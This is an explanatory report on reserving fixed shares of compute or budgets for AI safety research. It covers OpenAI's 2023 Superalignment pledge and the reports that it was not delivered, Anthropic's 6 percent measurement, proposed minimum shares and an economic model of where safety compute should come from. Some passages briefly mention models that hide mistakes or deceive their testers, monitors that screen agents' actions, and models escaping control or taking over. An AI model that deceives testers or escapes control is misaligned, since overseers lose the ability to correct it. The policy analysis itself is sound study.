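# Reserving a fixed share of budgets or compute for AI safety research, and how the share is lost

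## What it means to reserve a share for research

An earmark is a rule that reserves part of a budget, a revenue or an output for one stated purpose. Governments use earmarks mostly in taxation, where the practice is also called hypothecation (Smith and Hellowell, 2023, *Managing the Politics of Earmarked Health Taxes*). The earmark may be a separate tax or a fixed proportion of a broad one (Centre for Independent Studies, 2015). Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and policy groups have applied the same idea to AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, and a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites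 both as forerunners of newer proposals to make a minimum share compulsory.

How much an earmark reserves depends on its base, the total from which the share is taken. Twenty percent of a company's revenue, 20 percent of its chips, and 20 percent of the chips its researchers use are three different commitments. Several of the AI proposals set a floor, a minimum share that must go to safety research. A floor changes spending only if the company would otherwise have spent less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put about 6 percent of its AI research computing into safety in a sample week in July 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. (Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work, so the figure may be low.) A 5 percent floor on that base would not have increased safety's share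 that week. The test of an earmark is its additionality, meaning the research that would not have happened without it.

### Why fix the share in advance

A company in a competitive market has little incentive to fund safety research adequately. If it publishes a method for catching models that hide their own mistakes, rivals can copy the method for almost nothing, and much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the company's product. Capability research, which makes AI systems more able, improves the company's own next model. The company therefore spends much less on safety research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. It will still fund some, because customers prefer models that do what they ask.

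Gan sees a related pattern in the registration statement that Anthropic filed with US securities regulators in October 2026. Customers have historically wanted more computing power than the company could supply, yet it kept a large part for research. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of computing used for research above the revenue it would earn from customers, partly because research keeps the company ahead of rivals. On Gan's reading, a regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would trim that research share to fund more safety work. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would use the same incentive to stay ahead of rivals as a way to enforce a safety reserve. Companies would have to publish what they did with their reserved safety computing, so a company that used it for capability research would be funding research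 that every competitor could use.

These are reasons to spend more on safety research, but not yet reasons to fix the share, because a board could weigh safety against everything else each year and choose a larger amount. Safety is at a disadvantage in that yearly decision. The product team can show revenue figures, while the safety team's best results are accidents that never happened, and the outsiders those accidents would have harmed aren't represented. If the company announces a share in advance, somebody has to propose breaking the commitment in order to spend less, and people outside the company can check whether it was kept. The AI Futures Project says the attraction of compute rules in general is that they are quantitative and verifiable.

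A standard objection to earmarking in public finance is that needs change while the share stays fixed. ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries, calls the result budget rigidity, meaning that governments cannot fund new priorities because the money is already committed to old ones. An earmarked tax can raise too little or too much. ITEP, a US tax research institute, gives the example of states that rely on fuel taxes to pay for transport and run short as people drive less and cars burn less fuel. Gripentrog found in *Earmarking Tax Revenues in the District of Columbia* that the taxes earmarked for the transit authority exceeded what its fund needed by almost $150 million.

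For AI, the objection to a fixed share is mostly about timing. The AI Futures Project argues that limiting capability research to a constant percentage of compute gains most of its extra time while systems are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls such a rule unconditional, in contrast to rules that take effect only when triggered, for example by a risk assessment or a capability threshold.

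Gan compares a constant share with one that varies over time, in a scenario that starts from an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising safety's share of computing from 5 to about 15 percent and keeping it there cuts the chance to 57.7 percent. Varying the share, with a larger share at the start, cuts it to 51 percent for the same loss of service to customers. These levels follow from assumed risks and should not be read as forecasts. The comparison is more useful, since within the model the constant share achieves almost three quarters of the reduction that the varying share does. Gan also finds that a regulator who fixes the share before knowing how well safety research works gives up less than a third of a percentage point under the main assumptions, and at most 1.13 points when Gan varies them. If safety research also increases capability as a by-product, known as capability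 spillover, the loss reaches about 6 points in the main case.

The AI Futures Project wants to slow capability research late, whereas Gan's best rules put safety spending early and mostly cut capability research early too. Anyone replacing the constant share with a flexible one would first have to decide whether it should be larger early or late.

The usual defence of a fixed share is that discretion helps only if the people who hold it adjust spending to need. When a purpose has weak defenders, discretion tends to lead to cuts, so a fixed share that is somewhat wrong every year may be better than a flexible share that is right on paper but shrinks in each negotiation. A little theory supports steady funding. In *General Fund Financing, Earmarking, Economic Stabilization and Welfare*, Chen and Lee (2010) found that earmarked taxes stabilised their model economy, while payment from a general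 fund could cause fluctuations. But their result concerns whole economies and is weak evidence about one company's research budget.

One weakness of this defence is that earmarks can be popular for bad reasons. *Earmarked Taxation* (1999), a theoretical paper on parliaments that supervise separate taxing and spending agencies, shows that vote-seeking parliaments choose earmarks more readily than welfare-seeking ones and accept inefficiently high costs in exchange. Earmarks also don't reliably last. Britain has tried many, including a whisky tax for secondary schools and motoring taxes for roads, but few survived long, according to The Independent. The Centre for Independent Studies accepts that an earmark can do good, but thinks the necessary conditions are strict and rarely hold.

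### Four forms of the reserved share

The simplest form is a share of a budget, such as a rule that a science agency must spend a stated percentage of its research money on one class of project. This is fairly similar to an AI company's promise, because one organisation both holds and spends the money. Money moves easily between accounts, so a finance department can meet the percentage while cutting related spending.

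A reserved share of physical output funds research less directly. Some fishery regulators hold back part of the allowed catch, or of the permitted fishing days, to pay for research, an arrangement called a research set-aside. Someone has to catch and sell the fish before scientists receive any money. An AI company can run safety experiments on its reserved chips without selling anything first, which removes a step at which the research share might be lost.

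A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry or product, with the revenue assigned to a particular purpose. Australia has had a milk levy, and Britain once put one on cinema seats to help finance films. Of the four forms, a levy deals most directly with the underfunding problem, because every competitor has to pay and none gains an advantage by contributing less. It also partly separates the firms that pay from whoever spends the money. In contrast, a company that reserves a share of its own chips also decides how to use them, and unless somebody audits it, only the company tracks that use.

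The last form is a share of compute, the computing capacity an AI company uses. Companies usually count it in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Because chips differ in power, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would convert them all to a common unit based on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats compute as measurable by inspectors, for example in operations per second or memory. Inspectors would have to look beyond a company's own buildings, because some developers mainly rent their capacity from cloud firms, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

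An AI company puts compute to three main uses:

- serving customers, which means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work (engineers call this inference);
- capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods;
- safety research.

Gan's reference case gives customers 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Dean and Larsen's example, also invented, has more categories. Capability research gets 64 percent, customers about a fifth, other research 4 percent and classifiers that watch for misuse another 4 percent, while 7 percent of the capacity sits idle. Any percentage would change noticeably depending on whether those classifiers count as safety research and whether the total includes the idle chips.

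Compute cannot be stored. A chip-hour unused in March is not available in April, so any compute delivered late has to come out of later capacity. Compute is also easy to reassign. Anthropic's registration statement, which Gan quotes, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use. The pool also grows. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as many chip-hours half a year later without any new promise.

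### What an earmark adds

The headline percentage is only the start of the calculation. A simple formula gets from there to additionality:

> additional research = share × counted base × fraction delivered × fraction that truly fits the purpose − spending displaced

Take an invented company with 1,000 units of compute that promises 20 percent for safety research.

| Step | Calculation | Units left |
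|---|---|---|
| The company promises 20% of everything | 20% × 1,000 | 200 |
| The rule counts only 750 of the 1,000 units | 20% × 750 | 150 |
| The company delivers 80% of what it owes | 150 × 0.8 | 120 |
| 70% of the delivered compute fits the purpose | 120 × 0.7 | 84 |
| The company would have spent 34 units on safety anyway | 84 − 34 | 50 |

The company does 84 units of safety research, where it would have done 34 without the earmark. The earmark added 50 units, which is 5 percent of all the company's compute and a quarter of what it promised. The company could take every step in the table without lying. For example, it might have ordinary reasons for using a base of 750 that leaves out the chips that serve customers.

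Diversion means withholding reserved funds or spending them on something else, and it lowers the fraction delivered. Relabelling means counting towards the earmark work that would have gone ahead under another name, and it lowers the fraction that fits. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect similar pressure when regulators cap capability research, and want a definition that holds up even if companies reframe their activities to escape the category. A minimum share for safety research creates the same temptation, since a company can meet it by reclassifying existing projects as safety research.

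Displacement means cutting other spending on the same purpose because the earmark now pays for it. The New Statesman (2014) described both displacement and diversion when discussing a British tax earmarked for the National Health Service. Ministers could "borrow" the revenue for other programmes, or they could reduce the health service's funding from other taxes and leave its total unchanged. In the second case, the health service would be no better off even though it received all of the earmarked tax.

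Decoupling means separating the use or sale of a reserved resource from the research it is meant to pay for. It occurs mainly with earmarks that pass through a market. If an AI company rented out its reserved chips and promised the proceeds to safety researchers, decoupling would begin once the rentals continued whether or not any research followed. In the formula, decoupling lowers the fraction delivered, even though the chips may be fully in use.

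Because the first four terms multiply, repairing only one of them has a limited effect. In the example, the addition would rise from 50 units to 71 if the company delivered everything it owed, to 78 if it counted the full base, to 84 if it ended displacement, or to 86 if all the delivered compute fitted the purpose. Each of these results is less than half of the 200 units promised. If only 28 percent of the delivered compute fitted the purpose, the earmark would supply about 34 units, the same amount the company would have spent anyway. The earmark would then add nothing, though the company could still truthfully report 120 units delivered.

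The displacement term is also the hardest to measure. An auditor can look for the base, the delivery and the fit in a company's records, though what fits is open to some argument. The records don't show what the company would have done without the earmark, and last year's figure is a poor substitute because compute grows. Suppose compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, and the company in the example gave 3.4 percent of its compute to safety every year before the earmark. A year ago it had 250 units and used 8.5 of them for safety. An auditor who compared this year's 84 units with last year's 8.5 would credit the earmark with 75.5 units, but 25.5 of those would have come from growth alone.

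## What the share is a share of

Growth in compute can mislead an auditor, and it can also make a promise worth little even if the company keeps it to the letter. If compute triples every year, a fifth of the chips a company has today is only about 2 percent of what it will have in two years. The value of a pledged percentage therefore depends on what it is a percentage of and how long the company has to deliver it. It also depends on who may use the compute. OpenAI's July 2023 pledge left all three points open to argument.

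### OpenAI's 20 percent

The pledge appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a blog post by Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They announced a new team, which they would lead together, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. The team planned to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human and run it on a very large scale, which would require a lot of computing power. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the launch that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

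The words "secured to date" fixed the base at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it acquired later did not count. Press accounts often left out those words, which made the promise sound larger. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. Other reporters later shortened it to a fifth of the company's computing power, with no date.

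The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other jobs in the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work, all of whom said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

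According to these sources, the team had to compete for compute in OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between quarterly meetings, researchers could request extra capacity, known internally as "flex" compute, but leaders routinely refused the team. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

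The team had to renegotiate a four-year promise every three months, which a fixed share is supposed to prevent. The sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win those negotiations. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and never returned to work after Altman got the job back. Five sources said access to compute got worse from then on. Another disagreed and said the shortage went back to the team's first days. If that person is right, the problem began with how OpenAI budgeted for the pledge, and losing a powerful sponsor only added to it.

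Kahn's sources were anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, which OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back from people who criticised it. Former colleagues of a disbanded team may also have had grievances. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike made a similar public statement after resigning, that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

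### A fixed amount in a growing stock

One of Kahn's sources said nobody at OpenAI had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the commitment coming in the fourth.

A share of compute is easy to misread because "compute" can mean chips or chip-hours. If a company lends a team a fifth of its chips for four years, the team gets all the chip-hours from those chips in each of the four years. If the company instead gives the team a fifth of one year's chip-hours, spread evenly over four years, the team gets 5 percent of that year's supply annually. The loan provides four times as many chip-hours.

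Growth makes a bigger difference than this. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, or 4,000 in all. At the start it promises 20 percent to safety research.

| What the company delivers | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the first year's compute, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
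| 1% of the first year's compute for three years, then the rest of the 20 units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the first year's compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

OpenAI's wording fixed the base on the day of the announcement, so it doesn't support the 800 units in the bottom row, which a casual reader who hears "20 percent of compute" probably imagines. The other rows all fit the wording, and they range from a fortieth to a tenth of the 800 units.

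Delivering late also lets the company give up a much smaller share of its compute. Handing over 17 units would take 17 percent of its compute in the first year but 0.6 percent in the fourth. By then, the safety researchers would have spent three years with almost no compute while the company trained several generations of models without the benefit of their work.

The period over which a share is calculated can make it look larger, even after the company has delivered the compute. If the company gives safety 20 units every year while its total compute triples annually from 100 units, safety gets 20 percent in the first year, 6.7 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third and 0.7 percent in the fourth. Those four percentages average 7.4 percent, but safety received 80 of 4,000 units, or 2 percent. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but only the 2 percent describes how the company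 used its compute over the four years.

Tripling every year is close to what OpenAI actually did. Epoch AI cites the company's own figures for its capacity, measured in electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts. Had OpenAI lent that much to safety researchers and never taken any of it back, they would have held about 2 percent of its capacity by the end of 2025. (The amount "secured" by July 2023 may have been different, since the word could cover chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received.)

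Measuring in electrical power understates the growth in computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 384,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, a factor of 4.5, while power grew by a factor of about 3.2. Counting chips can also mislead. Epoch AI treats one GB200, a later Nvidia chip, as equal to 2.53 H100s. In a fleet with equal numbers of both, a team that received 2 percent of the chips, all of them H100s, would have only 1.1 percent of the computing capacity.

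A fixed dollar promise would also have shrunk as a share of spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If Anthropic had promised safety research an annual sum equal to a fifth of its 2023 spending, that sum would be about $87 million, or roughly 0.2 percent of spending at the current annual rate.

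A fixed amount still has some advantages. A company can't know how much compute a research programme will be able to use in three years, and a fifth of OpenAI's chips in 2023 would have been a lot for 25 people. If it is written down, a fixed amount also gives researchers a number to plan around.

### One team or the whole company

OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge covered safety work across the company. If so, judging whether OpenAI kept its word requires counting the compute used by every group doing safety work, not just the Superalignment team.

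The 2023 announcement supports part of this account. Leike and Sutskever called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", with work ranging from new methods to deployment. They did not promise that one team would control all the compute.

But they did name a purpose: to solve "superintelligence alignment", which means ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. They said the team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with risks like misuse, bias and disinformation. The pledge can therefore be read as covering several teams, but the text gives much less support for counting all the company's safety work.

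What counts toward the pledge could easily decide whether it adds anything. A company with 100 units of compute might already use 12 of them to test its current products and block misuse. If those 12 count, it can meet a 20 percent pledge with 8 more, but if the pledge covers only research on future systems, it needs 20 more.

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew, Farrow and Marantz reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. This agrees with what Kahn's sources said two years earlier. It is less than even 5 percent a year, whether the 1 to 2 percent refers to OpenAI's compute in July 2023 or to its growing total. If compute tripled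 yearly, 2 percent of the growing total over the team's ten months would equal about 3 percent of the July 2023 amount.

It does fit the version in which the team got 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI set no yearly minimum, so it could say at any time before then that most of the compute was still to come. But OpenAI disbanded the team, so the team will never receive that compute. OpenAI can still keep the pledge only if other groups can use the compute.

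OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division to avoid keeping them cloistered, Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Responding to Leike's criticism, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

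The argument has some force, because researchers who sit with the people building a model can find its faults sooner, and the methods they develop are more likely to end up in the product. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The new structure also makes a reserved share harder to follow. A separate team has its own budget line, but in a mixed research division someone has to sort the work project by project. Altman told The New Yorker, in remarks that Tech Brew quotes, that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company can reach 20 percent much more easily if it counts safety-adjacent projects.

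### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of its safety share, with a stated base and period, rather than promising a share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well its staff can oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Safety accounted for 6 percent of research compute in the sample week, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives as 13 to 20 July.

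Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it counted evenly mixed work as capability work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure is conservative compared with one that splits such work equally between safety and capability. Dean and Larsen propose a stricter rule for their own disclosures, under which any work with a positive effect on capability counts as capability work. Research that mainly serves safety but also makes the model somewhat more capable could therefore count as safety work under Anthropic's rule but as capability work under theirs.

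The share also depends on whether "safety" includes routine monitoring. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, and monitors screened every action before an agent carried it out. Screening on that scale takes compute and protects the company and perhaps others, but it isn't research. A company that counted it would report a higher safety share without doing any more safety research.

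Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warning that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. The caveat seems fair, since a researcher who spends a month working out how a model might deceive its testers adds almost nothing to the compute share. A serious effort can therefore have a low percentage, but an outsider can't tell from the number whether the effort is serious.

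A single week's measurement shows that Anthropic could produce such a number and roughly how large it was in mid-July, but it reveals little about the year. AI companies train large models in long runs that use a great deal of compute, and each run changes the total against which the share is measured. Suppose a company's safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week. Their share is 6 percent when all research takes 100 units, 4 percent when a big training run pushes the total to 150, and 10 percent in a quiet week of 60, although the safety work is the same. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which should help. Dean and Larsen imagine a disclosure every two weeks, each covering the whole time since the last, so that a company couldn't pick a favourable week.

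### From research compute to all compute

Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute, so comparing it with a share of all compute requires knowing how much of the total goes to research. Dean and Larsen's invented company uses 68 percent of its compute for research of every kind. If so, 6 percent of research compute is about 4.1 percent of all compute. In Gan's reference case, research gets 55 percent, which makes the figure 3.3 percent.

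Neither split describes Anthropic, but Epoch AI says most of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went to research and training. If that was still true in July 2026, and compute was divided about the same way as spending, safety research received between 3 and 6 percent of the company's total compute. The lower part of that range is more likely because Anthropic also has many customers to serve.

The base matters when people compare the figure with a proposed minimum. The AI Futures Project suggests minimums of 25 percent for safety and 70 percent for serving customers, so its base must be all compute. On that base, Anthropic's figure would be closer to 4 percent than to 6. Counting the misuse classifiers in Dean and Larsen's example as safety work would raise the total from 4.1 to 8.1 percent.

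Even a share of "all compute" depends on whose machines are counted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some AI companies' models in their own data centres and sell access to their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models is up to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI gave safety 20 of every 100 units in its own fleet, the share would be 20 percent without Microsoft's machines and could be as low as 16 percent with them. A good argument for leaving them out is that OpenAI may have no power to move them to research.

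Company accounts don't settle which compute should count toward the base. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud firms use to serve its models and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent compute and recorded only a fifth of the revenue. A rule that defined the base by what a company pays for would therefore include this compute for Anthropic but exclude it for OpenAI in that period. It is also hard to separate the compute used by Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory from what their parent companies use for things like recommending advertisements, and Epoch AI says the distinction isn't always clear.

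Anthropic published a second number, about 12 percent, and journalists disagree about what it measures. Soni, Mint and Business Today present it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* presents it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, in which case it does not measure safety work. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, merges the two numbers and says that 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

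The account that Soni, Mint and Business Today share is the most likely. It would mean that AI-driven research put twice as large a share into safety as Anthropic's research did overall. That is possible only if AI-driven research used at most about half of the research compute. At a quarter, for example, the remaining research would have put 4 percent into safety, and at half, it would have put in nothing.

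Anthropic's 6 percent covers safety work throughout its research in one week of 2026, while the 1 to 2 percent that Farrow and Marantz reported for OpenAI covers a single team in 2023 and 2024 and leaves out any safety work by other groups there. The two figures therefore don't show that Anthropic does several times as much. Converting Anthropic's figure to a share of all compute would narrow the gap, and adding OpenAI's other safety work would narrow it further, by an unknown amount. According to Business Today, Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish comparable measurements but acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for making them.

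## Proposed minimum shares for AI safety and who would pay for them

The 6 percent figure comes from one week at Anthropic. Several scientists and policy writers have proposed minimum shares for AI companies, ranging from 5 percent to a third. Any compute a company reserves for safety must be taken from serving customers or from capability research.

### From a third of budgets to a quarter of compute

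The largest and oldest proposed share dates from 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Science* published their paper, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, in 2024. A research budget covers salaries as well as chips, but not the cost of serving customers. In Gan's reference case, research of all kinds takes 55 percent of a company's compute. If money follows compute, a third of that is about 18 percent of the total, which is less than a 25 percent share of all compute. Including "ethical use" probably makes the target even easier to meet, since a company could count work on bias or privacy towards it.

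In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that a company use at least 70 percent of its total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The group mainly wants to slow the development of stronger models, with the slowdown in place by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that date fall between 2027 and 2030.

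Either the customer floor or a high enough safety floor could slow development on its own. The group combines them so that companies keep earning money while part of the compute taken from capability research goes to safety. Some safety research needs a lot of compute, for experiments in advance or for monitoring models while they run. A company could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

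Requiring companies to reserve a large minimum share of compute for customers creates a loophole. A company could arrange for a customer to generate training data on the reserved chips and then buy the data back, which would let it continue capability research while counting the compute as customer service. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

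The safety floor would start at about 5 percent of compute. The group wants it low enough that little harm would result if companies in effect used all of it for capability research. Regulators would raise it towards 25 percent once the reserved compute was producing safety progress without much capability progress. Anthropic used somewhere between 3 and 6 percent of its total compute for safety in July 2026, so the opening floor might not increase its share.

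A milder proposal appeared on the forum LessWrong in November 2026. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that 25 percent of compute go to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for comparing models, and that the share rise after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. To get the score of 205, ptd compares Chernobyl, which did about $700 billion of damage, with the 2026 hack of Binance, which did $3 billion to $6 billion and which ptd considers arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. The two disasters are roughly seven or eight doublings apart, or 34 to 39 points, so an AI attack on the scale of Chernobyl would score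 203 to 208.

Neither number is well supported, and ptd admits that the danger calculation is heavily simplified. Safety spending at a nuclear plant goes mostly to things engineers already know how to build, such as containment walls and backup cooling, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much research a field with unsolved problems needs. The trigger also comes late. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI will outperform top human experts at about 210, and ptd concedes that asking for 25 percent just before then looks like "a bad joke" beside that group's plans. The argument for the proposal is political, since companies or governments might actually accept a moderate demand with a clear trigger, and it would set a precedent for stricter ones.

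Writing for the AI Futures Project in November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed capping capability research at 15 percent of compute, with no separate minimum for safety. In their illustration, a similar cut reduces capability research from 64 to 19 percent of compute. About 32 of the 45 percentage points freed go to customers, and about 7 each go to misuse classifiers and non-capability research. A company could obey such a cap without doing any extra safety research by selling all the compute it freed. Dean and Larsen estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven improvement of AI by about a year. They don't expect that year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

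Congress does not appear to have taken up any of these figures. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require published safety frameworks and reports on models and incidents, and would create an emergency shutdown power. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi mentions no reserved share for safety in his summary of the bill, and notes that it does not require catastrophic risk to be brought below any level.

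Less formal plans also set no minimum share for safety. Six AI and chip companies promised in a White House accord in September 2026 to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named five elements that any effective AI law should have at a minimum, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include risk assessments and outside testing, but no share of compute. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, governments give companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into either making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. Because the proposal sets no percentage for safety, a company could put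 all of those resources into spreading existing AI.

### Customers or capability research

These plans reserve shares of different sizes, but most take the compute from capability research. The table shows two of them applied to a company that starts with Gan's reference split.

| Percent of all compute | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 50 | 5 | 45 |
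| A third of research goes to safety, total research unchanged | 36.7 | 18.3 | 45 |
| AI Futures Project's floors | 5 | 25 | 70 |

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find out when capability research really is the better source. It covers the period from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Throughout, a company divides its compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

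> x + s + i = 1

Every extra point for safety therefore comes from one of the other two. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and its pace depends on the research share:

> pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and xK is the part used for capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research when models of capability F help to do it, and Gan assumes it rises tenfold by the end. The exponent ε sets how strongly the pace of progress responds to compute. In the main case ε is one half, so a company that halves its capability research share still advances at about 71 percent of its former pace. It finishes in month 22 instead of month 18. The delay is short partly because total compute keeps growing, so the slowed company has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

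Safety research builds up knowledge, S, that reduces all later danger:

> danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the risk of running a model of capability F for a month, during which it has repeated chances to escape control. k(F) is the risk in each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slowing down adds months of exposure at each level, but it also gives knowledge more time to accumulate before the company reaches that level. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves later danger.

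Compute has diminishing returns in safety research too. In the main case, half of the learning at the reference share needs no dedicated compute, because researchers also learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore makes learning only about a fifth faster.

Customers lose some service however the company finds the compute. Gan measures this loss with an index based on the quality of the models and the compute behind them, in which each additional unit of compute adds less than the one before. A regulator limits the loss, in the main case to 11.5 percent of what customers would have received over the 18 months. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers' share at a constant rate, safety's share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent, while customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2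 percent.

Taking the next percentage point of compute for safety from capability research would remove 25 percent more danger than taking it from customers, because slower progress leaves more time to learn. But it would also delay the end of capability research by about three days, so customers would wait longer for better models and for more compute. Once that research ends, the half of the compute it used could serve customers, raising their share from about 35 to 95 percent.

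If customers can use all the freed compute, they lose about 68 percent more services when a point is taken from capability research than when it is taken from them directly. That additional loss outweighs the extra danger removed, so it is better to take the point from customers. Gan also considers the case where customers can use none of the freed compute, for instance because hardware built for training serves them badly. Taking the point from capability research is then better, because customers lose about 6 percent less and more danger is removed. The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the finish. Above this threshold the share should come from customers, and below it some should come from capability research too.

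The threshold is sensitive to several assumptions that nobody has measured well.

| Assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 63.5% | Depends on what customers can use |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% | Customers |
| Pace responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% | Capability research |
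| Pace responds in proportion to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Value of services levels off faster (fourth root) | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Period lasts 9 or 36 months | 60.6% or 60.9% | Depends on what customers can use |

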